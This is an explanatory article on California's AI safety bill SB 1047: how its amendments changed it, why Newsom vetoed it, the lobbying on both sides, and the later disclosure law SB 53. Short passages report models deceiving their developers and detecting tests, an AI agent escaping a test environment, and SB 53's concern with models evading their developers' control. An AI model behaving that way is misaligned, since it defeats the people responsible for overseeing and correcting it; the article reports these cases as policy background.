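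Until August, the bill required the Department of Technology to hire consultants and create the CalCompute service. The department expected to spend about $7.5 million a year on staff and consultants. The final text required only a plan. A 14-member consortium of academics, labor representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would have worked out how to build CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and what it would cost. Even the planning depended on the Legislature funding it in a budget.

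### What the amendments changed

The bill had included a state oversight body and a public computing cluster since at least March 2024, when the Senate Judiciary Committee noted them. The larger changes came after the Senate's first vote in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from that period dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

| | 5 June draft | 3 July draft | Final text |
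|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Main standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Annual compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
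| Largest fines for developers | Any violation | Any violation | Only violations that cause harm or pose an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | No fixed number; linked to 25 percent of the original computing | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| Outside audits | Voluntary | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

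As the bill stood in early June, a developer could qualify for a "limited duty exemption" from most of its duties by determining that a model would not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes. The developer could make this determination before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to test the model to qualify for the exemption but could not train it until it had qualified. The Chamber's point about testing was fair, but it was wrong about training, because a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it complied with the bill's duties.

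The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist. It also saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as inherently risky and then exempting some of them. The Chamber had complained that the exemption was impossible to obtain. The committee's amendments, which appeared in the 20 June draft, removed it, so the bill required every developer of a covered model to comply.

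The same committee changed how much fine-tuning would shift responsibility for a model to the company doing it. It replaced the old threshold, 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model, with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 operations, for which the old threshold was 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it lowered the threshold from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25.

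Below the threshold, the original developer stayed responsible, but the committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of models that others had altered so much. They estimated that a model's behavior can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to a leaked figure, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee chose to let the state adjust the thresholds as evidence came in.

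The $10 million condition, added in August, would have made little difference at first. At the speed and the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so anyone who reached the operation threshold would also have passed the cost threshold. The condition would have mattered if computing became much cheaper or if GovOps lowered the operation threshold. Small companies would then still have been protected, because no regulation could have classified them as developers for a fine-tune that cost less than $10 million.

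Until August, the bill would have created the Frontier Model Division, an office to review developers' annual certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, publish anonymized safety reports and write guidance. The division could have charged developers fees to cover its costs. California's Government Operations Agency expected the division and its board to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

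The 19 August draft abolished the division. GovOps would take over the regulations and guidance, and the Attorney General would receive compliance statements and incident reports. The draft kept the board that the June amendments had created to supervise the division, and expanded it from five members to nine. Abolishing the division probably weakened the bill more in practice than any other cut, because no one else was given the job of regularly reviewing what developers filed.

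A senior executive originally had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so knowingly lying in the certification could have been a crime. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated what counties might spend on jailing people for it. The 19 August draft replaced the certification with an ordinary signed statement. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected to "potential criminal liability", probably with this provision in mind. The Assembly's analysis of the 22 August draft still quoted that objection, although the perjury provision had already been removed.

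The July draft required a protocol that, if followed, would provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to specify in advance which test results would be good enough. By 19 August, the bill required reasonable care instead, and the protocol only had to identify a testing procedure.

An assurance standard concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, while a care standard concerns how the developer behaves. A company that did everything a careful developer could do, but still did not understand a new kind of model, might have failed the assurance standard and met the care standard. The change from assurance to care also brought the bill closer to California's ordinary negligence law, which judges already knew how to apply. The care standard would still not have allowed the company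 to release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Under the July version of the bill, the Attorney General could have sought the 10 percent fine for any violation by a developer from 2026 onwards. The developer in the earlier example, which trained a $139 million model without a protocol, could have had to pay up to $14 million even if nothing went wrong. The August amendments removed that threat. Until an accident happened, a company that skipped an expensive precaution would likely have faced nothing worse than an order to take it.

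In return, the state gained some freedom to seek court orders. The July draft allowed a judge to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped both the list of orders and the condition, so a judge could have intervened earlier, but with less explicit authority to order a shutdown.

The Assembly's analyses attribute the June and July changes to its two committees and to Wiener. Wiener made the August changes after advice from the industry, but the Senate's floor analysis does not attribute any of them to a particular company or group. The analysis describes the Assembly's amendments as having "drastically" narrowed what the bill required of developers.

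Some amendments weakened the bill's fines and its standard of care, but others made it stricter. The Assembly removed the exemption, made audits compulsory and then brought them forward by two years. The ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk had covered only commercial and public use, and the August draft extended it to a company's internal use.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to the official record in CalMatters. Some secondary sources report a smaller majority, based on an unfinished count. A bill needs 41 votes to pass, and members can add their votes after the outcome is clear, so early reports often differ from the final record.

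The Senate voted 30 to 9 for the bill the next day, compared with 32 to 1 in May. Only two senators had switched from yes to no, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Josh Becker, who had written another AI bill that year. Six of the other seven opponents had not voted in May. In the Assembly, Jacqui Irwin voted against the bill on the floor after supporting it in the privacy committee in June. The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September.

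## Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and training compute to choose which models to regulate. He thought a law might do better to consider the risks a system actually poses. He also argued that the bill could hold back innovation and lacked a basis in evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe.

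### Small models and the "false sense of security"

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about AI. He said smaller, specialized models, which the bill would not have covered, might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous".

Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen after far less training than a chatbot needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. SB 1047 had no equivalent. Developers can also pass abilities from large models to small ones through distillation, or training one model on another's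 outputs. For this reason, the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda called Newsom's point about small models "remarkably prescient" in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in his reply to the veto.

But distillation is also a reason to start with large models. A distilled model gets its abilities from a larger one, so a new danger will often appear in the larger model first, and testing the largest models can give early warning of what smaller ones may later be able to do. Training compute is therefore a fairly good proxy for which models will reach an ability first. It is a worse proxy for which models are dangerous, because a compute threshold no longer helps once models below it have the same ability.

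SB 1047 combined two approaches that Newsom presented as alternatives, regulating by computing power and evaluating a system's "actual risks". The bill used cost and computing power to decide which developers had to test their models. What those developers had to do next depended largely on the risks they found, although some duties, such as the annual audit, applied regardless of the results. A law without a size threshold would need another way to decide who must test. If it made everyone test, much of the burden would fall on startups and universities. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought that keeping entry easy for small businesses was a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

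The argument about false security also depends on SB 1047 making people relax about small models, for instance because legislators thought they had solved the problem. Otherwise the bill could not have made the public less safe, because small models were just as free of these duties after the veto as they would have been under the bill. People might have relaxed, but Newsom gave no evidence that they would have, and the Legislature could have passed a separate law on specialized models later.

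Mowshowitz did not believe this was Newsom's real objection. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. Michael Cohen, another critic he quoted, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

### Where and how a system is used

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. On this view, a small model that helps run an electricity grid deserves more scrutiny than a large one that answers customers' questions about refunds.

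Many harms depend on how a model is used. A model that ranks job applicants can discriminate, and a model that recommends a drug dose can injure a patient, even if training it took little computing. The employer or hospital using the model often knows more about these dangers than the company that trained it. Rules on particular uses suit such cases well.

Use-based rules are less suited to the harms in SB 1047. The same general-purpose model can answer questions about refunds and write attack software, so its developer cannot put it permanently in a low-risk category. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not regulate functions. It required the developer to consider whether the model was safe to release, and placed no duties on businesses that used it for ordinary tasks. A use-based law would give those businesses rules to follow, but a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service would ignore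 them.

Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose. Thieves can steal its weights during training, and an AI agent can escape a test environment, as happened in the incidents that preceded Newsom's 2026 order. A law that regulated testing or internal research as a high-risk use would be regulating development, much as SB 1047 did. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for these dangers and for open-weight models, since developers can't enforce limits on how people use weights they have published.

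The European Union's AI Act has rules for both uses and models. It regulates many systems by their use, with stricter duties for areas such as hiring and medical devices. It also places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and still asked the Legislature for rules on high-risk uses.

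### A broader law or a narrower one

Wiener accused Newsom of contradicting himself. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the governor's complaint was that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

Newsom wanted a law that was both broader and narrower than SB 1047. It would have covered models of any size, but only in risky settings. Those aims are compatible, since a state could regulate every AI system that controls a power station and leave every customer service chatbot alone.

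His position is harder to reconcile with his concern for small companies. SB 1047 exempted them by design, and the kind of law he described would have covered many of them. Representative Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat and former Speaker of the House, nevertheless thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia," rather than big technology companies, to dominate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill for exempting small models, which its drafters had used as a proxy for small companies.

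Some opponents of SB 1047 worried about what might replace it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had argued against the bill, warned that rules on how AI is used could overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork. He cited an earlier Newsom order that required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Samuel Hammond, an economist, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a law limited to frontier models.

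Some evidence suggests that Newsom meant what he wrote about small models. The day before the veto, he signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems and has no compute threshold. So he was willing to regulate developers of every size, at least lightly. But he later accepted a compute threshold in SB 53, which suggests that his objection to selecting models by size could be overcome.

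### Innovation

Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but he did not say which of its duties would do this or by how much.

The direct cost would have fallen on companies able to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model. The bill could more plausibly have affected smaller companies indirectly. Many startups build products on models that larger developers train, especially open-weight models. If SB 1047 had led a large developer to keep a model's weights private, those startups would have lost the chance to build on the weights, even though the bill placed no duties on startups.

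It was less clear that companies would have left the state. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company had its headquarters, so a company that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians might still have been covered.

Mowshowitz used share prices to test whether investors expected SB 1047 to damage the AI industry badly. On 17 September, after Newsom publicly expressed worry about the bill, its estimated chance of becoming law fell from 46 percent to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement that day in the share prices of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and no major movement on the Monday after the veto. He argued that if investors had expected such damage, Nvidia's shares at least should have risen.

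This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. If investors expected the bill to reduce Nvidia's value by 4 percent, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chance of passing should have raised the share price by only about 1 percent, which is easy to miss among a volatile stock's daily movements. Share prices also provide little evidence about startups, most of which are not publicly traded. Mowshowitz himself noted that damage to a source of quartz for the chip industry made that Monday's price movements harder to interpret.

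### Evidence and adaptability

Newsom also objected in his veto message that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the term, but he probably meant a study of how AI systems have developed and where they are heading, which lawmakers could use to decide which dangers to regulate and when.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft it. Their involvement is relevant, but it does not show that 10^26 operations was the right threshold or that the required precautions would have worked. Newsom had a point about how little anyone knew, since in 2024 no publicly known model had passed the threshold and methods of testing for dangerous abilities were still new.

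But SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence. Developers hold most of the information about what their newest models can do, and the bill would have made them run tests, record the results and report serious incidents. Waiting for better evidence before requiring this would have left the state relying on what companies chose to disclose. Newsom's objection is stronger against the bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, because the state would need to know more to apply a ban than to require a test.

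*A victory for innovation and open source*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, defended Newsom's demand for evidence. It argued that rules written without evidence can fail to improve safety and leave room for lobbying that enriches a few people. That is a real danger when lawmakers write detailed technical requirements, but SB 1047 had few of these because it left developers to write their own safety protocols.

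Newsom also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047 was fairly adaptable for a statute, because GovOps could change the compute thresholds and the standard of reasonable care was flexible. But changing the list of duties would have required new legislation. Newsom did not say which parts he considered too rigid.

### What Newsom conceded

Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since SB 1047 would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow a safety protocol.

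Newsom also accepted that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Many of the bill's opponents had argued that the federal government should handle AI safety. Newsom did not adopt that argument, which left him free to sign a state law on frontier models later.

In the meantime, Newsom pointed to work already under way. State agencies were studying how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure under his 2023 order, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. On the day of the veto, he also told Cal OES to expand its work on AI threats and named experts to advise him on new safeguards. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) quotes the announcement, which described SB 1047 as falling short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks.

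For national security risks, Newsom relied on the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance for AI companies. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, but it could not compel any company to take part or follow its guidance. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that guidance, so the bill would have complemented the institute's work.

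President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main federal contact for testing. The center was still responsible for evaluating national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its agreements with developers remained voluntary. Mowshowitz had warned just after the veto that if Trump repealed Biden's order, the public would depend on voluntary commitments for even minimal transparency. Trump was already promising the repeal when Newsom vetoed the bill, but Newsom did not account for that possibility in his veto message.

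### The campaign against the bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a 21 August 2024 letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also raised concerns about national security and American competitiveness, and wanted the federal government to set the rules. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Kwon objected to state regulation of frontier AI in general, so further amendments could hardly have satisfied him.

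Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta had a particular interest because it published the weights of its leading models, and the bill would have made it consider what others might do with them.

Investors fought the bill on behalf of startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were two of the most vocal opponents, and Brookings found that both had misdescribed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that it applied to fine-tuning at any cost, but it covered only fine-tuning that cost at least $10 million. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the perjury provision, since removed, had covered only deliberate lies. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto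 focused on open-source developers, and its signatories predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), the National Venture Capital Association and a dozen other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. In their letter, they compared a model's developer to the maker of an engine that someone else builds into a dangerous car, and objected that the bill would hold the maker "automatically liable" even if the engine had no defect. This overstated the developer's liability, because SB 1047 required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. But the worry about being held liable for other people's choices was real, and it is most serious for open-weight models.

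The coalition also anticipated Newsom's argument about size. It wrote that the bill was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it equated a model's size with its risk, when cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms unchecked. It suggested instead an executive order or a new bill the following year that built on the federal institute's standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise said the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

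Several California Democrats in Congress sided with the industry, which made opposition easier for a Democratic governor. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, noting that she rarely gave the state Legislature her views on its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight members, led by Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August, arguing that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call, a news site that covers Congress. They also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as disinformation and sexual deepfakes.

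The argument about immature methods was good and resembles Newsom's own demand for evidence. The complaint about neglected harms was weaker, because the Legislature passed other bills on deepfakes in the same session and Newsom signed them. After the August amendments, Democrats on the House Science Committee sent a second letter, telling the Speaker of the Assembly that there were "still substantial problems" with the bill. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

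Lofgren repeated after the veto that Congress should handle the issue, a position OpenAI and the business groups shared. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that her committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but that no committee had approved anything with the scope of SB 1047.

### The campaign for the bill

Wiener's best-known scientific allies were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. In August 2024, they wrote to state leaders with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it did not create a licensing system. The four feared that the next generation of AI would pose severe risks if companies developed it without enough care and oversight.

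Anthropic's support was more qualified. In a July letter, it wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and listed the changes it wanted, a position it called "Support If Amended". After the bill was amended in August, Anthropic said the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It never formally endorsed the bill. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the final version imperfect but a "promising first step".

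Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have come under the bill, supported it without reservations about its scope. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Musk called this a "tough call" and compared AI to other technologies that the government regulates because they pose a risk to the public. His and Anthropic's positions show that not all the companies facing the new duties considered them unworkable.

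In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a public statement supporting the bill, which put them at odds with some of those companies. They thought the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers. Their view carries some weight because they knew how the companies tested models, though they were a small share of the workforce.

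Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. They argued that companies would not prioritize safety enough without a law. Wiener likewise said that voluntary promises are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". He also described the bill as light-touch, since many large developers had already promised to do much of what it required.

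Support for the bill extended well beyond people who worked on AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, and more than 125 figures from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 62 percent of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it. The institute designed the poll with Ball so that a critic could check the wording. But few voters had thought much about the issue, so the poll was only a rough guide to how they would react to a veto.

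### Newsom's remarks and the motives others saw

Newsom had signaled his doubts before the veto. At a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, he warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". On 17 September, at the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, he said he was concerned that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

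He also suggested that he had not made up his mind. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had listened backstage at the conference as two leaders in the field argued about whether he should sign (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). With a bill like this one, he said, the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He was probably half joking, but the remark fits what Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED. Kousser said that officials who could not predict the bill's effects, and who heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, might have seen a veto as the safer choice.

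Critics gave less flattering explanations. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* attributed the veto to pressure from Silicon Valley, and Piper thought lobbyists had pushed Newsom into it. Mowshowitz considered three motives likely: concern about the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The Georgetown research center CSET reported that observers saw lobbying and the opposition of prominent members of Congress as key factors.

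Newsom had close ties to the industry. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his oldest child, and more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. None of this shows that money or friendship decided the veto. Newsom had also signed laws the industry opposed, including one in September 2024 that limited addictive social media feeds for children.

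Newsom's public remarks are better evidence of his reasons than his donors are. In the September remarks reported by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, he repeatedly spoke of keeping California's lead in technology and did not object that the bill left out small models. That objection became central only in his veto message, three weeks after the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had raised it with him. Fear of harming the industry was therefore probably the more important reason, even if he also believed what he wrote about small models.

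Wiener also objected to the process. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was moving through the Legislature, although Newsom had met several of the bill's fiercest opponents. If Newsom had raised the issue of specialized models in the spring, Wiener could have tried to amend the bill. By September it was too late to change the text because the Legislature had finished its work.

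### Why the Legislature did not override the veto

The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a list dated 8 October, includes SB 1047 among 66 vetoed Senate bills awaiting reconsideration. The bill had three more supporters in the Senate than an override required there.

An override would have been harder in the Assembly, where the bill had fallen six votes short of two thirds. Wiener's allies would have had to keep all of its supporters and win over six of the 15 members who had not voted or the 16 who had voted no. Democrats held 62 seats, enough to override the veto, but winning those votes would have meant asking members who had avoided taking a position on the bill to oppose their own party's governor.

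The Legislature probably would not have overridden the veto even if it had the votes. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses with more than two thirds of the vote, and the Legislature did not try to override any of them at the time. One was Wiener's bill on the companies that negotiate drug prices, which had passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Wiener called that veto "deeply bad" but did not call for an override.

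California legislators had not overridden a veto of a whole bill since July 1979, when they restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies over Governor Jerry Brown's objections. Their last override of any kind, in February 1980, restored a single spending item, according to Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024).

Legislators have practical reasons not to override vetoes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that governors tend to veto more bills after an override, especially bills by members who voted for it. Kousser added that some legislators are happy to let the governor veto bills they would rather not vote against themselves. Wiener thought the Legislature should occasionally override vetoes on important issues, but said reluctance to do so was part of the Capitol's culture. After the SB 1047 veto, he said he would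 work with Newsom's expert group on new legislation the following year.

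## The laws California passed after the veto

In the two years after the veto, Newsom signed three AI safety laws narrower than SB 1047. SB 53, signed in September 2025, drew on advice he had requested when he rejected the earlier bill. It requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents. SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, set rules for the outside bodies that assess AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire one.

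### The expert report

Li, who had criticized SB 1047, co-led Newsom's expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group released a draft in March 2025, and its reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final text, came out on 17 June and did not argue for or against any bill. It set out principles for lawmakers under the motto "trust but verify", which meant that the state should draw on what developers know about their own models but someone else should check their claims.

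The experts found that developers disclosed little. They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. The experts wanted more public information on all three, and on training data, cybersecurity and testing before release.

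The experts also wanted outsiders to evaluate models, because developers can disclose only what they know and may choose to withhold some of it. They pointed to ExxonMobil, whose researchers modeled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain, though they did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They were more immediately concerned that developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. They discussed a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in 2024.

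The group recommended a system for reporting harms that arise once people are using a model, since no safety policy prevents every accident. Existing regulators could act on many of the reports, and the rest would show where the state needed new powers.

The group called thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and did not rule out training compute as a measure, though Newsom had made it his main objection to SB 1047. It advised lawmakers to decide first what a rule is for, then choose a threshold to match, and to be ready to replace the measure if it stopped working. The group also described two changes that made training compute a less reliable guide. Developers were getting better results by using more computing each time a model answered a question, which a count of training operations does not include. And DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, showed that developers needed less computing than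 before to reach a given level of performance.

The report only partly supplied the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. The experts gathered evidence that models had become more dangerous since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also observed models deceiving their developers in experiments, and found that models could often detect when they were being tested.

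But the group did not forecast AI's progress itself, and instead repeated an international scientific report's conclusion that specialists disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. Much of the new evidence came from documents that developers had chosen to publish, so it supported compulsory disclosure more strongly than any particular limit on what developers could do.

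The experts instead questioned how much evidence a legislature should wait for. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. Lawmakers could also rely on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, and they could pass laws that produce more evidence where it was limited. This is a good answer to the veto message, since a disclosure law does not depend on a trajectory analysis and may help someone write one. But the testing and reporting duties in SB 1047 would have produced evidence too, so the argument does not favor SB 53 over the vetoed bill.

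### Which developers SB 53 covers

Wiener took up the group's recommendations within weeks. In July 2025 his office announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, amendments that added them to SB 53, his bill already before the Legislature. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using that much computing. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computing itself.

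SB 53 dropped the condition that the computing cost more than $100 million, so a fall in chip prices cannot take a model outside the law. It protects smaller companies through a revenue threshold instead. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with modest sales therefore counts as large if it has a high-revenue parent company, while an independent startup that has raised billions but sells little does not, even if its model is as capable as any.

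In the act's findings, the Legislature acknowledged Newsom's worry about small models, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law applied to them, and whether outsiders could check. Only the Legislature can make those changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let GovOps alter the operation counts by regulation.

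### Catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" takes the place of SB 1047's "critical harm". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
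- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 set no specific number of casualties, and its dollar threshold was half of SB 53's. It also covered attacks on critical infrastructure by a person using a model's precise instructions. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step falls outside that category, however much damage it does. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms but, unlike SB 1047, lists evasion of human control as a separate danger.

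The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so an attack that cut a victim's market value by $1 billion would not meet the threshold on that basis alone.

### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; publish material changes within 30 days |
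| Publish basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send Cal OES summaries of assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

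The framework resembles SB 1047's safety and security protocol. A large developer must describe, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

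The law does not set a minimum standard for any of this. A developer has to describe its approach to outside evaluation, for example, but could comply by writing that it rarely uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework it publishes, but it may loosen the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification. A developer with a weak framework mainly risks embarrassment, which matters more to a company that depends on public trust. Bommasani and colleagues had noted this general problem, citing scholars who call disclosure without real change "transparency washing".

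A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers little beyond the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Many developers already publish similar documents, called system cards or model cards, and the act allows them to use these as their reports.

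The public learns about a model's use inside a company only if the company chooses to disclose it, so the reports on internal use give the state information it might not otherwise get. But Cal OES receives only a summary of the assessment, and the developer can propose its own timetable for submitting summaries. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

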